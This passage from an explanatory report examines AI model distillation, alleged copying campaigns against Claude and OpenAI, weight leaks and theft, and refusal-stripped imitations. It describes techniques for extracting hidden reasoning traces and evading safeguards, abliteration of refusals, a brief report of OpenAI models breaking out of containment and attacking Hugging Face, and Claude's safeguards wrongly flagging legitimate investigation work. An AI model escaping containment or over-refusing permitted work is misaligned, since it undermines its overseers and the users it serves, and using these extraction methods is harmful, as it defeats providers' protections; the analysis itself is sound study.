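The sum is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's at every position. This approach goes back to Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), whose *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* gave distillation its name. They worked with models that sort inputs into categories, and argued that a teacher's wrong answers carry information. A good image classifier will rarely mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is far less likely still to mistake one for a carrot. To make such small differences count, they computed the probabilities with an adjustable "temperature" $T$:

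$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v / T)}{\sum_{w \in V} \exp(z_w / T)}$$

Here $z_v$ is the raw score the model gives option $v$, and $w$ runs over all the options. At $T = 1$ these are the model's ordinary probabilities. A higher $T$ brings them closer together, so the unlikely options have more influence on the student.

An outsider who gets only text from an API doesn't know $p$. That leaves ordinary next-token training, the same method that developers use to train a model on any other text:

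$$L_{\text{text}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log q_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The objective now depends only on the probability the student gave to $y_t$, the token the teacher wrote. Suppose a teacher is completing "The infection is probably…" and gives "viral" 60%, "bacterial" 30% and everything else 10%. The student learns from all these probabilities under the first objective, but under the second it gets only a single word, say "viral", with no sign that "bacterial" was a serious possibility.

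If the copier collects many answers, though, "bacterial" will appear in about 30% of them. On average, unfiltered text pushes the student in the same direction as the full probabilities would, but with much more noise, which is one reason a copier wants so many answers. Filtering changes the target, often for the better, because the student then imitates the teacher's successes rather than its typical attempts.

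Both objectives train the student on text the teacher wrote, but in use the student must continue from its own text, including its mistakes. *On-Policy Distillation* (Lu, 2025) describes a remedy in which the student writes the answer and the teacher scores every token. This again requires the teacher's probabilities. A copier who sees only the teacher's text can have the teacher grade the finished answer, but this gives one score per answer instead of the hundreds or thousands that Lu's method gives.

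### Why copiers want the reasoning

The answer to a hard mathematics problem may be a single number. A student trained on that number has a few tokens to learn from and no indication of how the teacher reached it. The teacher's reasoning trace, the text it produces while working towards the answer, can run to thousands of tokens and include false starts and corrections. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* says that traces can contain information missing from the final answer. Anthropic calls them the most valuable kind of data for distillers, as The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reported in October 2026.

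Providers now mostly hide the reasoning traces and show users a summary. According to the newsletter Interconnects, Google probably began hiding Gemini's traces because it feared distillation. Copiers have tried several ways to get around this. In the campaign attributed to DeepSeek in February, prompts asked Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already given. This produces a plausible reconstruction, which may not match the reasoning Claude used. Alibaba allegedly made Claude reason in the visible part of its reply by adding a fixed instruction to every request.

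Claude's API returned a coded reference to each hidden trace. Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, allegedly recovered the traces themselves by getting Claude to turn the references back into text in a new conversation. Independent researchers found related weaknesses at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July 2026. Their attacks stopped working after the companies acknowledged the researchers' report, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

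A student can still learn a lot without the traces. In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on the visible outputs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and the reasoning summaries its API returns. The student's success rate rose from 7% to 48% on AppWorld, which tests how well a model completes tasks in simulated apps, and from 3% to 28% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs.

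Another experiment, with the open-weight Qwen3.6-27B as the teacher, measured how much each part of the training data helped. Training on the teacher's actions alone raised the same student's score on AppWorld from 7% to 18%, and adding short summaries of the teacher's reasoning raised it to 35%. The summaries added more than the actions did, which is awkward for providers that show summaries as a safer substitute for the full reasoning trace. But the student was small and far behind its teacher, so it had a lot of room to improve. A laboratory whose model is already close to the frontier would probably gain less from the same data.

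### The alleged campaigns

Anthropic has made the most detailed accusations, first in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) and then in its September report on misuse. Anthropic counts exchanges, each of which is a request and the model's reply.

| Laboratory | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Alleged target |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Announced February 2026, period not given | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically acceptable replies to sensitive questions |
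| Moonshot | Announced February 2026, period not given | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use, coding, data analysis, control of a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Announced February 2026, period not given | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |
| Alibaba | May–July 2026 | Over 151 million | Reasoning traces, software engineering, long tasks |
| Moonshot | May–July 2026 | Over 23 million | Reasoning traces, replies to Moonshot's own customers |
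| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | Reasoning traces, replies to DeepSeek's own customers |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning traces, cleaning and grading of training data |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | Coding sessions, grading of answers |

In the three campaigns announced in February, the laboratories made more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, most of which they reached through resellers. The five later campaigns totaled about 190 million exchanges, and Alibaba made roughly four-fifths of them. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

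These figures come from Anthropic, which says its models were copied. Anthropic competes with all the laboratories it accuses, and it cites the campaigns as a reason to keep advanced chips from China. It also holds the logs, so outsiders can't check the counts. But it describes the evidence behind its attributions, including internet addresses, shared payment methods and details in the requests that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. OpenAI partly corroborates Anthropic's account. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect American models' outputs automatically and had used third-party routers to get around OpenAI's restrictions. OpenAI has the same commercial interest as Anthropic, but its account draws on its own traffic.

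The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much training data a laboratory obtained. Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, sent Claude more than 3 million requests in ten days of June, mostly to have it clean up text Zhipu had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to build training environments and study model designs. Claude served as a research assistant in that work, and might have been useful even if Alibaba had never trained on its replies.

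Some of the campaigns sent few requests through each account. Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days through 5,380 accounts. That is fewer than six a day for each, so a provider checking those accounts one by one would see nothing odd about the volume. Alibaba's campaign, by contrast, peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from over 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account, far more than a person would normally send.

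Anthropic alleges that when those customers asked for Kimi, Moonshot silently forwarded their requests to Claude, showed them Claude's replies as Kimi's and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. It says DeepSeek did much the same to selected customers who used its models through outside coding tools, such as Anthropic's own Claude Code. A copier that does this doesn't have to choose prompts, because customers supply a steady stream of real tasks. It would also mean that some people who thought they were judging Kimi were judging Claude.

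The customers did not know that their data was going to an American company. One user whom Anthropic thinks was probably linked to the Chinese military asked "Kimi" to analyse camera footage of a person under surveillance. Requests that DeepSeek relayed exposed working credentials for a Russian government database. According to Anthropic, the phone maker Xiaomi saved its customers' sessions and replayed them to Claude later, without showing the customers Claude's replies. Most of this traffic began when an extended free trial of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro model was ending, and Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered the trial partly to collect the sessions.

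OpenAI's most detailed public case is smaller. From 1 July 2026, OpenAI saw attempts to extract hidden reasoning from its models, and on 24 and 25 July it counted 16,000 such requests from more than 4,000 users. It found related activity across more than 15,000 users and had stopped that activity by 28 July, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. OpenAI attributed a core group to people associated with Moonshot, but could not say whether everyone involved belonged to one operation. It described the attempts as "not necessarily successful".

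Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* (2026) raised the possibility that Moonshot had used this material to train Kimi K3. But K3 came out on 16 July, eight days before the two-day spike, so most of those requests came too late to affect the released model.

Moonshot denied in July that K3 was a product of distillation. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said that month that it was "too early" to judge whether his company's models had been used for distillation. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reported that Z.ai did not immediately reply when Reuters asked about Anthropic's allegations in October. Alibaba did not answer Reuters' questions about its published research on distillation.

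When US officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitment, according to a US official who spoke to Reuters.

### How much of the student's ability comes from the teacher

The same US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic took a position between these two in February, saying that the laboratories' rapid advances depended "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. Settling this would require training the same base model with and without the teacher's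 data, which only the accused laboratories could do for their own models.

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, says it has chosen not to distil. Zhu Wenjia, who leads part of its model training, explained why in a talk on 3 December 2026, published in IT之家's *字节朱文佳回应“Seed 为何不蒸馏”* (2026). Zhu called distillation the easiest way to release a fairly strong model within months, and said that adding a few trillion tokens of good distilled data after the main training quickly makes a model much more capable. The drawback is that the team can then no longer judge the quality of its own pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Zhu also expects distillation to lose value as models' reasoning becomes harder to read. ByteDance has an interest in presenting its slower progress as a matter of principle, but Zhu's account of the short-term benefit runs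 against that interest, which makes it more persuasive.

A rough calculation suggests that the alleged campaigns were large enough to matter in the way Zhu describes. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges averaged 10,000 tokens each, a reasonable guess for long coding tasks, they would contain about 1.5 trillion tokens. Zhu puts the pre-training data of the leading American laboratories at perhaps 200 trillion tokens, based on industry guesses. Distilled data on this scale would be a small addition to pre-training, which the student's developer still has to do and pay for, but a very large addition to the later stages, where a model learns to reason through problems and use tools.

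Small experiments show that a better teacher doesn't guarantee a better student, and that imitation can damage skills the student already has. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities* tested several pairs of models, fine-tuning the student in each pair on the teacher's replies to ordinary chat questions. Most students kept their scores on general knowledge and following instructions, but some became much worse at mathematics. The chat data had nothing to do with mathematics, so a copier who chose prompts carefully might avoid the problem.

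In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) of the AI company CTGT found another case where the teacher's superiority made no difference. They trained one student on answers from a more advanced Chinese model and another on its own answers, and both reached the same score in financial reasoning. The improvement seems to have come from the training procedure, though one finance task is weak evidence about the difficult programming work that the alleged campaigns targeted. *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary* acknowledges that research on the relative value of distillation and reinforcement learning is also unsettled.

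Researchers have also looked for traces of the teacher model in finished models. A group from the University of Tübingen, the Max Planck Institute and two other organisations gave several models the opening words of hidden reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Kimi K3 often continued in a strikingly similar way, according to *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?* in The Indian Express. A DeepSeek model and the American open-weight model Inkling did not resemble Claude in this way.

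The researchers said that their work "cannot causally establish distillation". The release dates support their caution. The public had access to GPT-5.6 Sol for only a week before K3 came out, so K3's resemblance to it probably has another source, such as earlier OpenAI models that reasoned in a similar style. Timing also weakens the accusation by Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable to improve K3. Fable 5 was available for three days in June and then from 1 July, fifteen days before K3's release. Moonshot could have trained K3 on a late batch of Fable's answers in that time, but those answers can hardly explain most of what K3 can do. Anthropic's evidence against Moonshot mainly concerns Opus, which had been available for much longer.

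Distillation therefore probably saved some of these laboratories a good deal of time and money in the later stages of training. Nobody has published the comparison needed to support the much stronger claim that it was "the main reason".

### Dangerous abilities that cross over

A provider can block questions about how to attack a computer network or alter a virus, but someone copying its model may not need to ask them. Anthropic reports from its own research that a distilled model can acquire dangerous abilities in biology or cybersecurity even when the copied exchanges contain little about either. Anthropic attributes this to the student model learning general reasoning, which improves its performance on nearly every task. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that training an open-weight model on a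 safeguarded model's harmless answers can increase the open-weight model's harmful abilities.

OpenAI studied whether hidden reasoning makes this transfer stronger. It trained two copies of the same pre-trained student on a teacher's work in programming and defensive security. One copy trained on what an ordinary user sees: final answers, summaries of the reasoning and the teacher's use of tools. The other trained on the exact reasoning traces. OpenAI then tested both on cybersecurity benchmarks.

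After fine-tuning, the student with the full traces usually did better. According to Okdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), once both students had also gone through reinforcement learning, that student stayed ahead only when it could use the most computing power tested for answering. With less, the other student did better. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* mentions the advantage with more computing power but omits the reversal with less.

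OpenAI concludes that protecting the traces may limit the transfer of cyber abilities. This is reasonable for an attacker with plenty of computing power, who could let the model think for a long time about one valuable target. For someone with less computing power, the visible output was the better training material after reinforcement learning. The comparison also measures only what the traces add, so a student trained on visible output alone may have gained dangerous abilities too. Hiding the traces would not prevent that.

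Tests of Kimi K3 suggest that some specialised skills are harder to copy. The British and American government AI institutes tested K3 on 41 real flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google Chrome. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 scored 32.2%, against 76.2% for the leading American models and 24.4% for Zhipu's GLM-5.2. The American models took full control of the target in 20 of the 41 tasks, and K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the American models, though it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

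The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain the pattern. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests about hacking, so K3 would have learned a lot about programming from Claude's answers but little about attacking software. The institutes tested the American models with those safeguards off, which revealed abilities that someone copying the models could hardly have accessed. This explanation is plausible, but K3 may simply be behind. The British institute had earlier estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones in cybersecurity, and K3's results fit that estimate whether or not Moonshot distilled anything.

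Zhipu seems to have targeted the missing skills directly. The company is the main example of copied cyber abilities in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), which reports that Zhipu turned public records of software flaws into hacking exercises before releasing GLM-5.3. After giving up on the better-protected Fable, Zhipu reportedly collected solutions to these exercises from another American company's top model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. A US government assessment rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity so far and found that it could build a working attack from start to finish. GLM-5.2 had managed no full exploit in the institutes' tests. The improvement would be expected if the copying worked, but Zhipu presumably made other changes too, and no published test separates their effects.

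## Downloadable copies: leaked weights and home-made imitations

Leaked weights have all of the original model's abilities, unlike a distilled model, which has some of its teacher's. The two best-known leaks, in 2023 and 2024, both involved files that a developer had already given to outsiders.

### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

In February 2023 Meta, Facebook's parent company, announced LLaMA, a family of language models in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. Meta offered the weights to approved researchers, government officials and members of civil society, according to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. Soon after Meta began taking applications, a user of the message board 4chan posted a BitTorrent link to the entire package, as *Runaway LLaMA* recounts. BitTorrent is a file-sharing system that lets everyone who downloads a file pass pieces of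 it to others, so Meta could not have withdrawn the file by shutting down one website.

Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (2023) reported that by 8 March anyone could download LLaMA, alter it and use it for whatever they liked. Meta did not deny the leak and said it would keep sharing its models with researchers. It had vetted the people it gave the file to, but could not control what they did with it afterwards.

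A model from the French company Mistral also leaked in January 2024, when an anonymous user posted a compressed version called miqu on Hugging Face. Other users already had their own copies when, within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was an older Mistral model leaked by an employee of a customer with early access.

Customers of today's closed frontier models never receive the weights, so they can't leak them. A thief would have to break into the computers of the developer or its cloud partners, or recruit someone who works for one of them.

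### Theft of frontier weights

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly reported the theft of a frontier model's weights. The April break-in to Mythos Preview gave outsiders access only to the hosted model. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) summarises Anthropic's later account of what was apparently the same incident. Contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key that worked for the model. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, and found that the contractors had not reached any weights or customer data.

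The lack of reported thefts is only weak evidence that none has happened, because a thief may have little reason to advertise. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, argues that a state such as Russia could not make money by selling access to a stolen model, since it lacks the chips and the scale to match OpenAI's prices. A state that wanted the model for hacking or intelligence work would keep the theft quiet. Banerjee allows that selling access could make money if the model had never been on public sale and its performance for the price was among the best available. Mythos Preview meets the first condition. Withholding a model may therefore make its weights more valuable to a thief, although the thief would still need a lot of hardware to serve customers.

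The usual scale for how well a developer protects model weights comes from a 2024 report by the think tank RAND, which defines five security levels by the attackers the developer could probably stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 should stop routine operations by the most capable state hackers, and level 5 should stop their top-priority operations.

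On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. The report relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify it, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Neither company disputed the rating in the replies described in ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). Anthropic said that countering advanced state-backed attackers would take more investment, and OpenAI said it used several layers of protection, including AI tools.

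The rating fits Anthropic's earlier risk report, from February 2026, in which the company said it protects the weights of its stronger models against most non-state attackers, such as criminal gangs and corporate spies. It excluded from this claim state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten other groups with state-level resources, and insiders with access to the systems that process the weights. RAND's level 3 does cover insiders, which may explain why Anthropic was rated "just below" it.

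Anthropic's report also lists ten of its controls. A second employee must approve any request for access to the weights, only approved devices can log in to the systems that hold them, and staff with special privileges must log in again every hour. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems. Its weights fill several terabytes, and at 100 megabits per second even two terabytes would take almost two days to copy out, which gives the company time to notice. (Anthropic doesn't publish its actual limit.)

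By August Anthropic had released a much more capable model, but the scope of its protection had not changed. According to rud.is, Anthropic said that no frontier developer could yet stop the most sophisticated state attackers, and that doing so was getting harder. New data centres give attackers more targets, and the security of the providers that run them varies. Anthropic also expects stealing weights to become more attractive as it closes other routes to its models, for instance by checking customers' identities and making distillation harder.

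That is a version of the argument that limits backfire, made by a company that imposes them. But it applies to very few people, because a programmer who loses a cheap reseller account will not break into a data centre, and the states that could do so already had strong reasons to try.

Models kept off the market can also be stolen. Anthropic's August report disclosed an internal-only model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. TheZvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, says that theft of the internal model would be extremely bad and objects that Anthropic still treats state attackers as out of scope.

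OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* summarizes the company's approach to security. In August OpenAI said it was raising security standards in its research environments, at great cost and with delays to its research. The immediate reason was that its own models had broken out and attacked Hugging Face. Some of the barriers that contain a model also help protect it from a state's hackers, but containment work doesn't necessarily stop them.

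### Qwable-v1

The downloadable models that carry Fable's name are home-made imitations, not stolen weights. Hobbyists and small companies make them by training an open-weight model on a modest number of Claude's answers. One of the earliest was Qwable-v1, whose name combines Qwen and Fable. A developer known as lordx64 had trained and checked it by 15 June 2026, three days after Anthropic switched Fable 5 off.

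lordx64 documents in *Qwable-v1*, the model's download page, how it came about. The starting point was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 35 billion weights, of which it uses about 3 billion for each token. lordx64 had already fine-tuned this model on reasoning from Claude Opus 4.7, and now fine-tuned the result again on 4,659 examples from Fable 5. The second round took 14 hours on one rented chip and cost about $70.

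The Fable examples came from 953 sessions, recorded by a group called TeichAI, in which Fable 5 worked as a coding agent, reading files, editing them and running commands. Another group, Glint-Research, added text of the model's reasoning to each step and published the collection. lordx64 then removed duplicates and 204 working API keys for the AI hosting company Groq, and converted the rest to Qwen's format.

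Fable's API did not return readable reasoning. Glint-Research added the reasoning text in this data afterwards, and it may be a reconstruction of what Fable's reasoning could have been. lordx64 still calls the collection the only viable source of Fable's reasoning in plain text.

Qwable also provides little evidence that the shutdown of Fable caused the copying. TeichAI must have recorded the sessions while Fable 5 was on general sale, because nobody could use it afterwards. (lordx64 dates the shutdown to 22 June, ten days after it happened.) lordx64 had already made similar models from Opus 4.7 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.6, neither of which was under such an order. If anything, the shutdown held the project back. lordx64 planned further versions as more transcripts of Fable's work became public, but warned that no more transcripts might appear.

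### fable-coder and the removal of refusals

Another imitation, fable-coder, comes from a company called Dappit Labs. Like Qwable, it starts from lordx64's Opus-trained version of Qwen and uses Glint-Research's collection. But Dappit Labs started from a version of the Opus-trained model that another developer, huihui-ai, had modified to remove its refusals.

Refusals are the only safeguard that stays in the weights when somebody downloads a model, and people with modest resources can remove them. Volunteers routinely do this to new models with a common method called "abliteration" and give the results away. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, called the safeguards on open-weight models "effectively meaningless" for this reason.

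Altered models of this kind are popular. Around early July 2026, a Hugging Face user's list of favourites, floatingtowel27's *Models*, included two versions of Google's Gemma 4 altered not to refuse requests, with 202,000 and 154,000 downloads. It also included "uncensored" models from 2023. People who downloaded the Gemma versions wanted a model that doesn't refuse, not a way around limits on access, since anyone can download Gemma for free. They would presumably want such a model even if every frontier model were on sale everywhere.

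Some people who download these models will have had good reasons. CBS News reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face turned to open-weight models for its investigation because Claude's safeguards wrongly flagged the work as an attack. But Achilles1089's download page for Dappit Labs' model, *fable-coder-35B-A3B*, leaves compliance and safety to whoever runs the model.

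Removing the refusals probably matters more for misuse than the training on Fable does. Open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones in November 2025, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Without refusals, someone looking for dangerous help can get whatever help the base model can provide, and training on a thousand examples of web and game programming adds little to that.

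### What a few thousand examples can change

So little training probably changes a model's style more than its ability, and lordx64's own description largely supports this. The Fable data is essentially one developer's work over a week, mostly on websites and games, and 81% of the examples end with the model using a tool such as a file editor. Qwable formats its tool requests as in the training data, but only when it's instructed to act as a coding agent or the conversation already contains a tool's output. It didn't reliably learn the tools' names and makes up plausible ones instead. lordx64 attributes Qwable's reasoning to the earlier training on Opus and expects no improvement in mathematics or science from the Fable data. Qwable may also introduce itself as Claude.

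Qwable was also trained on very little Fable data, drawn from fewer than a thousand sessions. According to rud.is, Anthropic's August report counts a distillation attack as successful only if the copier gets roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and the student model clearly improves at high-risk tasks. Alibaba's alleged campaign involved 151 million exchanges with Claude, more than 30,000 for every example in Qwable's Fable data. lordx64 also distributes the changes from the Fable training separately, as a file of 50 to 100 megabytes, about a thousandth the size of the full model.

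lordx64 does claim that Qwable outperforms the original Qwen at coding as an agent. Yet every benchmark on the download page is marked "pending", including the one for that skill. Dappit Labs has published results for fable-coder, from tests it ran itself with one attempt per problem.

| Test | What it covers | Base model, refusals removed | Previous round of training | Released fable-coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
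| HumanEval | Short programming problems | 90.2% | 90.9% | 90.2% |
| MBPP | Basic Python programming | 73.0% | 76.2% | 78.2% |
| GSM8K | School arithmetic | Not reported | 95.0% | 94.7% |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | Not reported | 89.4% | 88.2% |
| AIME | Harder competition mathematics | Not reported | 71.7% | 73.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge of many subjects | Not reported | 77.2% | 79.8% |

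Fable-coder's most encouraging result is a gain of 5.2 percentage points over its base model on MBPP. The scores fit a test of 500 problems, so it solved 26 more than the base. A difference of about 13 could easily be luck, so the gain is probably real but not certain. Its HumanEval score did not improve. Dappit Labs concludes that the training preserved the base model's reasoning, but readers can't check this without the base's scores on the other four tests. It also reports "no regression on any axis" against the previous round, although three of the six scores fell slightly.

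Even if the gain on MBPP is real, it may not have come from Fable. Dappit Labs mixed Fable's sessions with others from Opus 4.8, and for the final round it kept only sessions whose code passed its tests. Training on working code might have helped regardless of which model wrote it. In the finance experiment by Yu and colleagues, a student model improved as much from its own answers as from a better teacher's. Distinguishing these explanations would require a control model trained the same way on Qwen's own successful sessions.

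Still, small amounts of training can affect a model's ability as well as its style. An earlier round of fable-coder, which restarted from the base model with a filtered set of data, scored 71.3% on HumanEval, compared with 90.9% for the round before. Kopiczko and colleagues found large gains on realistic tasks when they trained a small model on GPT-5.6 Luna's visible work. Neither Qwable nor fable-coder has a published score on such tasks, and nobody outside the two projects appears to have tested either model.

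A White House memo of April 2026 made a similar point about much larger copying campaigns. It warned that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" but can seem comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, according to Daily AI Bites (2026). A $70 copy surely falls short of the original too, and its maker's choice of tests may hide the gap.

### Famous names and download counts

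Hugging Face showed 319 downloads of Qwable-v1 and 635 of fable-coder in a month. Those counts cover only the full-size files, which need expensive hardware. Both makers also offer compressed versions for ordinary graphics cards, which are counted on separate pages, so the totals are probably higher.

Other imitations have spread much further. In floatingtowel27's list, a version of Gemma 4 with "fable5" in its name had 675,000 downloads, and a model called Qwythos-9B-Claude-Mythos-5 had 1.68 million. Both are compressed models small enough to run on a home computer, which helps to explain their popularity. A set of transcripts from Fable 5 coding sessions had about 17,000 downloads, so a fair number of people may have wanted to make their own imitations.

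Download counts are a rough guide to how much a model is used, because one person can download a file several times, automated systems do so constantly, and many people try a model once and delete it. The counts do suggest wide curiosity about models named after restricted ones. But a model's name is poor evidence of what it was trained on. Mythos 5 was open only to a small group of approved users, so a hobbyist would have struggled to collect its answers. The maker of Qwythos might have used answers from Fable 5, which has the same underlying model, or something else.

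OpenMythos takes its name from Claude Mythos but is not a copy of it. It describes itself as a "theoretical reconstruction" based on public research and speculation, with no connection to Anthropic. Its author, Kye Gomez, guessed that Mythos passes text repeatedly through the same group of layers, whereas most language models use each layer once, and published code for a model that works this way. Anthropic has said nothing official about the architecture, as *Architecture Verified, Mythology Intact* points out, so outsiders can't tell whether the guess is right.

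Even if the guess behind OpenMythos is correct, it would not give anyone Mythos's abilities, because OpenMythos comes without trained weights and produces gibberish until somebody trains it. Training it to the level of a frontier model would take the same data, computing power and expertise as building any other frontier model. Counting it as a leaked copy of Mythos would greatly overstate how much has leaked.

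### How copied abilities spread downstream

Once someone publishes a copied model or the data behind it, other developers can build on it without contacting the original provider. The data TeichAI recorded over a few days went into Glint-Research's collection, which was used to build both Qwable and fable-coder. huihui-ai removed the refusals from lordx64's Opus-trained model, which then passed to Dappit Labs. This spread is sometimes called a distillation cascade. All of these models would still be available even if Anthropic closed every account TeichAI had used.

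These two projects are unusually open about their sources, but they disagree about what obligations come with using them. lordx64 released Qwable under a licence that requires people who offer it as an online service to share their source code, because Glint-Research's data carries that condition. Dappit Labs used some of the same data but regards a model's weights as independent of its training data, and chose a licence without the condition. Both tell users to check Anthropic's usage policies for themselves, but a developer working from a later derivative of either model may never learn of the need to check.

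The copying may also have begun earlier than either project has recorded. Alibaba's researchers have described training some smaller Qwen models on material from OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o. No published evidence connects that work to the version of Qwen used to build Qwable and fable-coder, but the makers of those models would have had no way of knowing whether there was a connection. Indirect copying also makes it harder to identify copiers. If a model writes like Claude, its developer may have questioned Claude directly or used a public dataset that somebody else made from Claude's answers.

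Larger models spread in the same way, with more at stake. Anthropic warned in February that when a laboratory publishes a distilled model, the model's abilities spread beyond any single government's control. According to Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Congress has begun to scrutinise American companies that build on distilled Chinese models. *The distillation panic* warns that such measures could hurt American developers more than Chinese ones, who will probably carry on regardless.

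Military users can use the same models. Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models* cites a February 2026 analysis by the think tank CSIS, which found Russian military developers adapting Qwen, DeepSeek and other Chinese open-weight models for use in Ukraine. They run the models on computers cut off from the internet, for tasks such as processing intelligence and analysing reconnaissance. Wildeford argues that distillation from American models therefore strengthens Russia's forces too. Distillation can help Russia in this way, but how much it helps depends on how much the Chinese models gained from it, and Russia would probably use them even if they had gained nothing.

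## Which protections a copy keeps and loses

Trained refusals are the only protection built into a model's weights. A copy that runs on somebody else's machines loses all other protections unless its new operator replaces them.

| Protection | Original reached unofficially | Distilled imitation | Leaked weights | Modified open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Kept | The student's own, which the copying may weaken | Kept until somebody removes them | Whatever the modifier leaves in place |
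| Filters on requests and answers | Kept | Lost, though the maker can add its own | Lost, though a host can add its own | Lost, though a host can add its own |
| Account monitoring | Weakened: the provider sees the account but not the user | Only on the maker's own service | Only if a host chooses to do it | Only if a host chooses to do it |
| Incident reporting | The provider can report what it notices | Up to the maker | Mostly up to victims | Mostly up to victims |
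| Updates and recall | Kept | The maker can update its service but can't recall published weights | Lost | Lost |
| Legal duties | Stay with the provider | Depend on the maker's size and the computing power used | Stay with the developer but barely cover the leaked file | Rarely reach the modifier |

Resold access and leaked weights keep the original model's refusals, though anyone who holds the weights can remove the refusals with further training. A distilled imitation has its own refusals, which come from training before or after the copying. Someone who modifies an open-weight model can leave its refusals alone, damage them by accident, or remove them on purpose, as huihui-ai did with Qwen.

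A provider's filters still cover a reseller's customers because their requests pass through the provider's machines. Moonshot can filter requests to the Kimi models it serves, but not requests to downloaded copies. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that developers can't apply classifiers, monitoring or bans to every user once the weights are public.

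Unofficial copies weaken incident reporting as well as monitoring. Anthropic could describe the orthopoxvirus application because it had access to the conversation, even though it couldn't name the virologist. If the same person had used a downloaded model on a private computer, no company would have had anything to report. The first evidence of an attack carried out with such a model would usually come from the victim.

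When a provider improves its filters or withdraws a model, the change also applies to resellers' customers. The June shutdown of Fable 5, which lasted nineteen days, would have cut them off along with everyone else. Nobody can withdraw a model file that has been downloaded. AISI counts this as a permanent loss of control, but also as one of the benefits of open weights, since users can build on a model that its developer can't change or discontinue.

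### Whether refusals survive distillation

The table's least certain entry is the one on refusals in distilled imitations. Somebody copying a model's programming skills collects working code and discards refusals, which teach the student model nothing about programming. The student sees thousands of helpful answers and hardly any refusals. Several experiments have tested how this affects the student.

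Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, copied the medical model Meditron-7B. They sent it 48,000 questions from public medical datasets and used 25,000 of the answers to fine-tune LLaMA-3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, for about $12. They then gave Meditron, the copy and the untuned LLaMA 50 harmful prompts, such as a question about faking a heart attack to get into hospital. A safety classifier flagged 43 of the copy's answers as unsafe, compared with 33 of Meditron's and 23 of the untuned LLaMA's. On 5,000 more prompts written by another model, the unsafe rates were 65% for the copy, 49% for Meditron and 48% for the untuned LLaMA.

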